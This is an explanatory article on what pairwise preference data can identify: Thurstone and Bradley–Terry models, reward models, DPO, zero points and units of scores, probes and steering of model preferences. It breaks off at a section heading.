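# What internal representations can pairwise preference data identify and instill in a model?

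## What is pairwise preference data, and what would it mean to find a preference inside a model?

Pairwise preference data are records of choices between two options. In work on language models, each record contains a prompt (the text a user sends), two responses to it, and a label showing which response someone chose. Developers use these records late in training, once a network has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, to move its answers towards ones that people like. Psychologists were already fitting scales to paired comparisons in the 1920s, using items such as weights, handwriting specimens and children's drawings. With language models, researchers can also read and alter the internals of the network trained on the records. They can ask whether anything inside it corresponds to a preference, and whether the records contained enough information to determine what that preference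 was.

### What a record holds

A record has the form $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (w for "win") and $y_l$ the rejected one. Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" One response explains the scattering of light in two sentences, the other gives the same explanation after a page of history, and the annotator picks the shorter one. The record includes the prompt, both responses and which one was chosen, but not the annotator's reasons or how close the choice was.

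Annotators often supply more than this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the team split each ranking into all its pairs, which makes 6 records from four responses and 36 from nine. Other teams ask annotators to grade how much better one response is than the other. Early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training with human feedback. Lambert adds that in practice almost everyone reduces these grades to chosen and rejected before training.

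Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, and most later work gives the same reason for using comparisons. Their annotators watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and picked the better clip. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such choices, collected in under an hour. The team also fitted the same system to exact reward totals instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. Neither format was consistently better on the Atari games, so the main argument for comparisons is that people can make them reliably.

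A second advantage of comparisons, which Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, is that they can separate two items that a person would put in the same category of a rating scale. A disadvantage is that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

### From choices to a scale

Ask someone to compare the same two handwriting specimens on several days, and the answer will sometimes change. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, turned that inconsistency into a means of measurement. On his account, looking at a specimen produces a momentary impression of its excellence. The impression varies from one occasion to the next, with a normal (bell-curve) distribution around a typical value, and the specimen with the higher momentary impression wins. Write $m_A$ and $m_B$ for the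 typical values, $d_A$ and $d_B$ for the standard deviations of the impressions, and $\rho$ for the correlation between them. The law is then

$$m_A - m_B = z_{AB}\sqrt{d_A^2 + d_B^2 - 2\rho\, d_A d_B}$$

where $z_{AB}$ converts the observed proportion of choices for A into a position on the standard normal curve. An even split gives $z_{AB} = 0$ and hence no separation.

The full law has too many unknowns to be practical, so Thurstone went through a series of simplifications. The last of them, with equal spreads and no correlation, is the usual form of what statisticians now call the Thurstone model:

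$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{2}\,d}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two specimens whose typical values lie one standard deviation apart split the choices about 76 to 24.

The Bradley–Terry model makes a slightly different assumption, that the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the score of A minus the score of B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

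*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes how Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley–Terry model for chess players in the late 1920s, and how Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The paper also retells an argument from the 1960s that shows how close the model is to Thurstone's. Suppose a momentary impression is made up of a large number of small stimuli. If the impression is their average, its distribution is normal and the Thurstone model follows, whereas if it is the largest of them, the Bradley–Terry model follows.

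If three responses have scores 2, 1 and 0, neighbouring responses differ by 1. The Bradley–Terry model then gives odds of $e$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, that the better neighbour is preferred, which is a probability of 0.73. The highest and lowest responses differ by 2, so the odds are 7.4 to 1 and the probability is 0.88. A Thurstone model tuned to give the same 0.73 for neighbours predicts 0.89 for the highest and lowest. Telling 0.88 from 0.89 would take roughly four thousand comparisons of that single pair. This is why Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about equally well, and why the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

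A *utility* is how strongly a model of choice assumes the chooser likes an option. A *score* is the number that a fitted model assigns to a response. *Location and scale* are the zero point and unit of a score. The zero point is arbitrary, since scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, and the unit depends on the assumed amount of noise. *Transitivity* means that preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. Its strictest common form for choice probabilities is *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Both models guarantee this property, which is why 0.88 exceeds 0.73 in this example. Neither model can therefore fit a chooser who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

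Thurstone attributed the noise in comparisons to a single observer whose judgments vary from day to day. He extended his law to groups, which he considered safe "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices". Preference data for language models come from groups. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions that would justify the Bradley–Terry formula for such data. Each response has one true utility, to which each annotator adds a personal bias. An annotator always makes the same choice on a given pair, so the randomness comes from which annotator is given the pair. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry model results.

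The two readings can produce the same numbers. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they all shared the same utilities and every pair were equally hard, that rate would mean each annotator picked the better-liked response about 84% of the time. The rate would be the same if each annotator's choices were perfectly consistent but, on every pair, about 84% of them preferred one response and the rest preferred the other. An agreement rate therefore can't be used to distinguish indecision from *annotator heterogeneity*, which means real differences in preference between the people who supply the labels.

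### Two ways to train on the records

With a handful of items one can estimate a score for each. Public "arenas", where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots, work this way: Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. In training data, by contrast, annotators usually compare a given response with just one other, and the developer needs scores for responses that nobody has written yet. The remedy is to have a network compute the score from the text. A *reward model* is a network trained on pairwise preference data to give each response a score $r(x,y)$, which then serves as the reward in further training. For each record its loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

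$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice. Training pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down. The gradient has the same size for both scores, equal to the probability the model currently gives to the opposite choice. It is 0.27 if the chosen response leads by 1 and 0.73 if it trails by 1, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

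Developers use a reward model to change what a language model writes. They have the language model generate responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher rewards. They also penalize it for moving away from a reference copy of the language model, usually the version from before this stage. A setting called $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

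*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the RLHF problem. Its exact solution is a model $\pi$ that multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Read backwards, the formula gives the reward in terms of the model:

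$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Both responses in a record answer the same prompt, so the last term drops out when one subtracts their rewards. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

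The first fraction is the odds between the two responses under the model being trained, and the second is the corresponding odds under the reference model.

Training now changes the probability of text. Each step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, most strongly on pairs that the implied scores rank wrongly. The loss depends only on the odds between the two responses, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Small differences in score correspond to large changes in these odds. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a lead of 1 requires the odds to shift by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, from their value under the reference model. This is less drastic than it sounds for a response of several hundred words, because its probability is a product of hundreds of small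 factors.

### Reading and altering the inside of a network

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a vector for every token, called the *activation* and written $h$ below. It is a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. Later layers compute from it, and the last layer's activations determine the next token. Any information about a response that the network carries forward must be somewhere in these vectors, but it may be spread out or in a form that people can't recognise.

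A linear probe is a test for one such piece of information. The researcher freezes the network, collects activations for many texts whose labels are known, and fits a weight vector $w$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ predicts the label. For example, *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) had a model accept or reject offers to split 100 tokens of play money, and trained a probe to predict the answer from activations. A *difference probe* is a linear classifier that predicts the preferred item from the activation of one item minus that of the other:

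$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h_A - h_B)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with $w \cdot h$ as the score. Statisticians have fitted the same formula since 1973, using ordinary traits of the items instead of activations. A reward model has this form too, because its score is normally a linear function of the last layer's activation. But reward-model training changes the whole network to make the score fit the preference data, whereas training a probe leaves the activations fixed. If the probe succeeds, $w$ gives a *preference direction*, a direction in activation space along which an item's position predicts how much the chooser prefers it.

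Successful prediction shows that the activations contain the information. *Steering* tests whether the model uses it. The researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, $h \to h + c\,v$, and checks whether its behaviour changes. The vector $v$ is often the probe's direction, and $c$ sets the strength and sign. If steering along a supposed preference direction makes the model choose an option it would otherwise have rejected, the direction influences the choice rather than only correlating with it. However, a strong enough push in almost any direction disrupts a network, so the researcher needs to compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

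### Utilities, scores and representations

The word "preference" can refer to the utilities of the people who choose, the score fitted to their choices, or whatever a network represents internally. In InstructGPT, the utilities, if that is the right description of them, belonged to about 40 contractors. The score came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The internal representations of interest were in another network, with up to 175 billion parameters, which was trained on rewards, not directly on the comparisons. DPO removes the separate reward model, but a score computed from the probabilities of whole responses is still different from the activations that produced those probabilities.

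The contractors' utilities reflected their instructions as well as their tastes. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could correctly make different choices in the two settings. Thurstone had made it a first requirement to specify what the observer is to judge. The InstructGPT team was careful to say that its procedure aligns the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

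A good fit also implies nothing about the mechanism that produced the choices. Thurstone did not guess at the process behind a judgement. He let readers call it "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical", and he called the scale "at best an artificial construct". A fitted score summarizes choices, and people or networks could make the same choices with nothing inside them that resembles a single number.

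Data of a given kind *identify* a quantity, such as a preference, if an unlimited amount of that data, under stated assumptions, would leave only one possibility for it. To *instill* something is to put it into a network by training. Identification depends on the data and assumptions and need not involve a network, whereas what training instills also depends on the network, the loss and when training stops.

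Suppose physicians compare answers to medical questions and care only about accuracy. If length varies independently of accuracy across the pairs, unlimited comparisons would identify their preference, including how much accuracy counts and that length doesn't count at all. But a small network trained on those pairs won't acquire the preference if it can't tell an accurate answer from a fluent mistake. If the accurate answer is instead always the longer one, no amount of such data can separate a preference for accuracy from a preference for length. A network trained on these pairs may well learn to favour long answers, which the physicians never wanted.

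### Choices that train a model and choices that measure one

The preference data discussed so far records people's choices between responses, which developers use for training. Researchers also collect pairwise choices from trained models to measure the models' own preferences. They offer a model two options, record which one it chooses, and fit scores to the results. The two kinds of data are easy to confuse because they look alike and the same formulas fit both. But the models in these experiments usually choose between tasks to perform or states of the world, rather than between answers to a prompt as annotators do.

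Knowing who made the choice is not quite enough to sort the cases. Developers often use a language model instead of human annotators, and Lambert describes training pairs that involve no chooser, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem paired with an incorrect one. These are still training data, and they can reveal the standard that someone applied in labelling them. Choices elicited from a model are evidence about that model, whatever its developers intended.

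In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out, with pairs drawn from a pool of 6,000 tasks. From these choices they fitted a score, called a "utility", to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations at the marker that ends the user's turn. On tasks held out from training, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted scores at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

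That correlation alone would not amount to finding a preference. A model may prefer some topics to others, in which case a probe that only detects the topic will predict its choices well. Gilg and colleagues distinguish representing an ice cream as cold, which describes it, from representing it as good, which evaluates it. They therefore compared their probes with probes on a separate text encoder, which has access to a task's content but not to the model's evaluation of it. The probes on the models' own activations did better. They also steered Gemma by adding the probe direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. Across the range of strengths, this moved Gemma's probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.01 to about 0.99, while random directions had no effect.

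Even this leaves room for doubt about how the model chooses when nobody intervenes. The review *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) notes that, in the same experiments, steering had no effect on the larger model, Qwen, and removing the direction left natural choices essentially unchanged. A direction can therefore predict choices, and even override them, without the model needing it to choose.

A fitted score can also fail to predict a model's behavior outside the kind of choices used to fit it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted scores to models' choices between outcomes, and all 28 fits predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. The experimenters then told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, sometimes one with a high score and sometimes one with a low score. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake compared the work.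 The paper reports a gap between the preferences implied by the models' choices and their behavior when those outcomes were the prize.

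## Do comparisons fix a zero point or a unit for the score?

Pairwise comparisons never fix a zero point. They fix a unit only if the choices are somewhat inconsistent and someone makes an assumption about how noisy they are. Many uses of a score need neither a zero point nor a unit, but some common ones, such as discarding every response below a cut-off, depend on information that the comparisons don't contain.

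### One free constant for each connected group

Under the Bradley–Terry model, choices depend only on differences between scores. Adding a constant $c$ to every score therefore has no effect on any choice probability:

$$\sigma\big((s_A + c) - (s_B + c)\big) = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

The same holds for the Thurstone model. Cattelan fits one to the choices of 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics, who compared six European universities as places to spend a semester. Cattelan sets Stockholm's score to 0 as the reference, which puts London at 0.98, Paris at 0.56 and Barcelona at 0.33. Making the six scores sum to zero instead lowers each by 0.41 and puts Barcelona at −0.07. Both versions give London a 66% chance of being chosen over Paris, and neither indicates whether the students would enjoy Barcelona.

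The convention for setting the zero point affects how precise the scores appear. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, prove that requiring the scores to sum to zero gives the smallest total variance. If one reference item's score is set to zero instead, a poor choice of item makes all the other scores look less certain.

A single convention is enough only if comparisons link all the items. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), defines identifiability relative to a comparison graph, which has a point for each item and a line between any two items that someone compared. If chains of lines connect all the items, one convention fixes all the scores. If the graph is in separate pieces, the scores in each piece can be shifted by a separate constant. Cattelan gives the example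 of two beverage studies with no drink in common, which can't show whether the favourite in one would beat the least popular drink in the other.

Preference data for language models are an extreme case. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so no line joins one prompt to another, and a dataset with 50,000 prompts has at least 50,000 separate pieces. Any score $r(x,y)$ fits exactly as well as

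$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

where $f$ can be any function of the prompt. Longer rankings don't help. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes out the algebra for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by supposing that the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Each pick has a probability of the form $e^{r_k}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$. Adding $f(x)$ multiplies the top and bottom by $e^{f(x)}$, which cancels. InstructGPT's rankings of up to nine responses therefore leave $f(x)$ as free as single pairs do.

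A reward model still has to output a number for each response. Its prompt-dependent offset $f(x)$ comes from the network's initial weights and how it generalizes, not from the annotators. Two networks can therefore fit the same comparisons equally well but differ in which prompts they score as having good answers. For the same reason, comparisons can't determine the weight of a feature that both responses in every pair share, and a difference probe has no zero point.

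### How DPO chooses a zero

The term in DPO's formula for the reward that depends only on the prompt is $\beta \log Z(x)$, where

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

is the total by which one divides to make the probabilities sum to one. Both responses in a record share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels from the DPO loss. What remains for each response is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probabilities under the trained model and the reference model.

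Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same choices and lead to the same optimal language model. Adding $f(x)$ multiplies the weight of every response by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and normalization cancels this factor. DPO can therefore drop $\beta \log Z(x)$ without restricting the preferences it can represent. Dropping it selects the reward in each equivalence class for which $Z(x) = 1$. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) likewise states that the rewards DPO can represent include the true one only up to a shift for each prompt.

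Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $Z$ is 2.79, its logarithm is 1.03, and DPO's version of the scores is 0.97, −0.03 and −1.03. Starting from 12, 11 and 10 gives the same result. A score of zero means the trained model produces the response exactly as often as the reference model did. If the reference probabilities had been 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same preferences would have given 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. This zero depends on what the reference model tended to write, and it doesn't separate good responses from bad ones.

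In real data, annotators usually compare only two of the countless possible responses to a prompt. Each remaining response is a separate piece of the comparison graph. If DPO raises or lowers the implied scores of both compared responses by the same amount, its loss doesn't change, but probability moves between that pair and the responses nobody compared. A chosen response can therefore become less likely while the loss falls. The requirement that probabilities sum to one determines a unique score only once the score differences between all possible responses are fixed, and most of those differences have to come from the network's generalization.

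### The unit is the assumed noise

Suppose a chooser has a utility $u$ for each option, and each momentary impression adds random noise whose spread is $\tau$. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the result is a Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}\right)$$

In their survey, Fang and colleagues trace this reading to a 1977 paper by the psychologist John Yellott. Doubling both the utilities and the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so we can infer only the ratio of utilities to noise from choices. An annotator who has strong preferences but reads carelessly can produce the same data as one whose preferences are half as strong and who reads with half the noise.

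The Bradley–Terry model sets the noise scale $\tau$ to 1 by convention. A score difference of 1 then means the higher-scored response is preferred with odds of 2.7 to 1, but it doesn't measure how much the chooser would give up to get that response. If the actual noise varies between prompts, so does the unit. For example, if physicians find dosage errors easy to spot and tone hard to judge, the fitted scores will spread further apart on dosage questions, even if the physicians care equally about both.

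The relative sizes of score differences depend on the assumed shape of the noise, mostly for lopsided pairs. Replacing the Gumbel noise in Bradley–Terry with normal noise gives the Thurstone model. If one pair splits 73.1% to 26.9% and another splits 99.3% to 0.7%, the score differences under Bradley–Terry are 1 and 5, so the second is five times the first. Under Thurstone, they are 0.62 and 2.47 standard deviations of the noise difference, so the second is about four times the first.

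Repeated choices can in principle test that assumption, because with the right noise distribution the score difference between A and B plus the score difference between B and C equals the score difference between A and C. However, telling the two models apart on one moderately lopsided pair takes thousands of votes, and training sets usually have one vote per pair. Even a perfect logistic fit wouldn't show that single impressions have Gumbel noise, since a symmetric noise distribution also gives exactly logistic differences.

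### Perfect consistency leaves the unit open

If annotators always choose A over B, the loss $-\log\sigma(s_A - s_B)$ keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it. Lester Ford gave the general condition for finite scores in 1957: however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Otherwise, at least some score differences have no finite best value. Wu and colleagues extend this condition to the log-odds scores used here.

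Most reward-model data would fail this test badly if each response had its own free score. With one label per pair and each response in only one pair, every response has won or lost its only comparison, so its score would go to plus or minus infinity. A reward model has finite best-fitting scores only to the extent that responses share the network's weights, so that fitting one label works against fitting another. If the network is large enough to fit every label, its scores can still grow without limit.

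Something other than the annotators' choices then sets the unit. If a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(s_A - s_B)^2$ is added to the loss for a single record, the best difference is about 1.6 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and about 3.4 when $\lambda$ is 0.01. Stopping training early has a similar effect. The gradient shrinks roughly as $e^{-(s_A - s_B)}$, so with a fixed step size, each further unit of difference multiplies the total number of steps by about 2.7. The allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues made doesn't solve the problem, because the loss still falls as the difference grows. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty that provably keeps the optimum finite, so the penalty helps determine the unit.

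With DPO, an infinite score difference means infinite odds between two responses, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports a warning from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, that without a separate reward model for regularization, DPO may converge on a model that always gives the same answer. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a squared loss with a finite target. For each record, the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one should rise by $1/(2\tau)$ from the reference model's value, where $\tau$ here is the strength of the penalty. The developer therefore sets the score's unit explicitly by choosing $\tau$.

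Even when choices are inconsistent enough to give finite scores, near-certain choices measure score differences poorly. An error of half a percentage point changes the estimated difference by 0.02 at a choice rate of 50%, but mistaking 99% for 99.5% raises it from 4.6 to 5.3. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses with similar rewards, though annotators find these pairs hard to judge.

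### Why pairs cannot recover Thurstone's full law

Thurstone's original law gives each item its own spread and each pair of items its own correlation. A positive correlation could mean that people who especially like one response tend to like the other too. Comparisons, however, depend only on the variance of the difference between two impressions. Cattelan gives two covariance matrices that no set of comparisons can distinguish:

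$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.125 & 0 \\ 0.125 & 1.5 & 0.375 \\ 0 & 0.375 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first matrix, all three items have equal spreads and are uncorrelated. In the second, the spreads differ and two pairs of items are correlated. Yet the variance of the difference is 2 for every pair in both matrices. For items 2 and 3 in the second matrix, for example, it is $1.5 + 1.25 - 2 \times 0.375 = 2$. In general, choosing any number $d_i$ for each item and adding $d_i + d_j$ to the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ leaves the variance of every difference unchanged, provided the result is still a valid covariance matrix.

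Cattelan reports that a model of this kind for $n$ items needs $n + 2$ constraints. One sets the zero point, one sets the unit, and the other $n$ deal with the numbers $d_i$. Even this assumes that each judge compares every pair, so that the data show which choices go together. If different people judge each pair, the data consist of one choice rate per pair. Three items then give three rates, but fixing the zero point and unit still leaves four free quantities in the model: two differences between means and two ratios between spreads. Such data therefore can't confirm the assumption of equal spreads and zero correlation, the simplification that made Thurstone's law practical.

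### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a general test of whether such gaps matter. They treat a source of data as a function $f$. If $R$ is the true reward, $f(R)$ is everything that unlimited data of that kind would show. Reward functions with the same $f(R)$ form a group, and the division of all reward functions into such groups is the *invariance partition* of $f$. Unlimited data can identify the right group but not the right member. An application is another function $g$, for example from a reward to the behaviour that maximizes it. It tolerates the ambiguity if every member of a group gives the same result:

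$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

They apply this to an agent that moves between states and collects a reward at each step. A trajectory is a sequence of steps, and its return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. An annotator compares trajectories, as with the video clips of Christiano and colleagues. If the annotator's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model of the returns with a known amount of noise, and any fragment of a trajectory can appear in a comparison, then unlimited comparisons determine the reward exactly, except for steps that can't happen. No constant remains free because the fragments include single steps and an empty fragment, whose return is zero. Comparing a single step with the empty fragment shows whether the step's reward is positive.

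If the annotator compares only complete trajectories from starting states, the comparisons again leave the constant undetermined. Suppose we add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that equals $k$ at every starting state and zero at any state where the task ends. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel except at the start, so every return changes by $-k$. The value $k$ must be the same for all starting states because the annotator may compare trajectories that begin in different ones. For a language model, the prompt is the starting state and the whole response is a single action. Annotators never compare responses to different prompts, so $k$ can differ from prompt to prompt and becomes the $f(x)$ above.

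An annotator who never makes mistakes provides less information than one who sometimes does, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two returns are. Error-free comparisons show only which return is higher, and multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change that. In some environments, more drastic distortions also preserve the order. Skalse and colleagues stress that learning from mistakes depends heavily on knowing the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. Choices between lotteries, meaning random draws from specified sets of trajectories, reveal the relative sizes of differences between returns without any noise, but they don't fix the zero point or the unit.

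Most of the data sources the paper analyses are enough to find the best behaviour in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are not enough when outcomes are uncertain, because an order of preference doesn't show whether a gamble is worth taking. Comparisons also may not be enough in a new environment, because they contain no information about steps that are possible there but were impossible in the old one.

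The same test applies to common uses of a reward model. The table shows whether the result of each use stays the same if one adds a separate constant to the scores for each prompt, or multiplies all the scores by one positive number.

| Use of the score | Constant for each prompt | Common multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several responses to a prompt | Same | Same |
| Find which of two models has the higher mean score on the same prompts | Same | Same |
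| Find which of two models has the higher mean score on different prompts | Can change | Same |
| Keep responses that score above a fixed threshold | Can change | Can change |
| Train a language model with a penalty of fixed strength $\beta$ | Same optimum | Different optimum |

Two models' average scores can be compared over the same prompts because each $f(x)$ is included in both averages and cancels in the difference. It doesn't cancel when a single model's averages are compared across different prompts, so those averages can't show that the model does better on medical questions than on legal ones. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier RLHF work shifted rewards to average zero for each prompt. This helps training by reducing the variance of the reward, but it doesn't recover the missing constants, because it treats the average response to every prompt as equally good.

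The multiplier matters in training because the optimal model depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$. Doubling the reward therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{2r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/2)}$$

In the earlier example with scores 2, 1 and 0, the optimal probabilities are 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. Doubling the scores changes them to 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. So a $\beta$ that works with one reward model may be too small for another that ranks every response identically but was trained for longer.

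### Adding anchors

Fixing a zero point requires data other than comparisons within a prompt. Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts, judging which better answers its own prompt. Enough of these comparisons would join the separate pieces of the graph and leave one free constant instead of thousands, though the judgments would be harder to make. Cattelan notes that recovering a zero point takes further choice experiments or assumptions, and cites Thurstone and Lyle Jones (1957) and Ulf Böckenholt (2004).

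An additional experiment with bundles can fix the zero point. Suppose people choose between item C and a bundle of A and B, and the utility of the bundle is the sum of the utilities of its parts. Adding a constant $c$ to every item's utility raises the bundle's by $2c$ and C's by only $c$, so the constant affects the choices. The utilities of two answers to one question don't add in this way. A more natural test for language models is to ask whether a response is better than no response. That gives each prompt a meaningful zero, but the zeros are comparable across prompts only if having no answer is equally bad for every prompt. This seems unlikely when one prompt is a question about an overdose and another is a request for a limerick.

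Other data can reveal the relative sizes of differences. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as response time, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. It ranks comparisons by speed within groups, such as all those by one annotator, and trains the score so that faster decisions have larger differences. In simulations with known utilities and artificial response times, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% as much data. Under suitable assumptions, such rankings identify utilities except for their zero point and unit.

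Judgments of single responses against fixed standards can supply both. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a Gaussian reward model, which gives each response a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, as in Thurstone's law with unequal spreads and no correlations. Comparisons alone leave the zero point free, along with a common multiplier for all the means and standard deviations. The remedy is two anchors: labels for whether a response's momentary utility exceeds a low threshold $t_1$ and a high threshold $t_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of passing them, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ the corresponding positions on the standard normal curve. Then

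$$z_1 = \frac{r - t_1}{s}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{r - t_2}{s}$$

These are two equations in two unknowns, with the solution

$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = t_1 + s z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". A response that is acceptable 84% of the time and good 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If it is acceptable only 69% of the time and still good 50% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 2. 0 and 1 are arbitrary, but they mean the same thing across prompts as long as the human or automated labelers use the same standards throughout.

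The proof identifies the mean and standard deviation from the anchor probabilities alone, though the comparisons can make the estimates more precise. Fang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of their method when it trains on both kinds of data. The smaller of the two datasets limits how fast the bound shrinks, so collecting more comparisons doesn't make up for having few anchors.

They tested the method on simulated responses with known means and standard deviations, training small networks on comparisons and averaging over 20 random seeds. The two-anchor model recovered both the means and the standard deviations, while models trained only on comparisons did not. The two-anchor model improved as the share of responses with anchor labels rose from 10% to 100%. It got worse when they corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels, but still clearly outperformed the Gaussian model without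 anchors. The simulation drew the anchor labels and the comparisons from the same utilities, so the proof's assumptions held by design.

Real preference datasets rarely include such labels. The team created them with an existing reward model or with language models as judges, and placed the thresholds at quantiles of the resulting scores. The zero point and unit therefore came from those systems, not from the annotators who made the comparisons. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, which has several annotators per pair, accuracy on the test set RewardBench rose from 78.7% with the plain Gaussian model to 83.8% with labels from one of the judges. That gain doesn't show the benefit of a fixed zero point or unit, because neither affects which of two responses has the higher score. The improvement more likely came from the information the judge's labels added about the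 quality of each response.

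## Can a single score represent the choices, and what does it learn when it cannot?

A single score can represent the choices exactly only if the odds of choosing one response over another always equal the ratio of two numbers, one for each response. When the choices don't meet this condition, training still returns the score whose predictions come closest to the choices on the pairs the developer collected, so a different selection of pairs can change the score and even reverse its ranking of responses.

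### When an exact score exists

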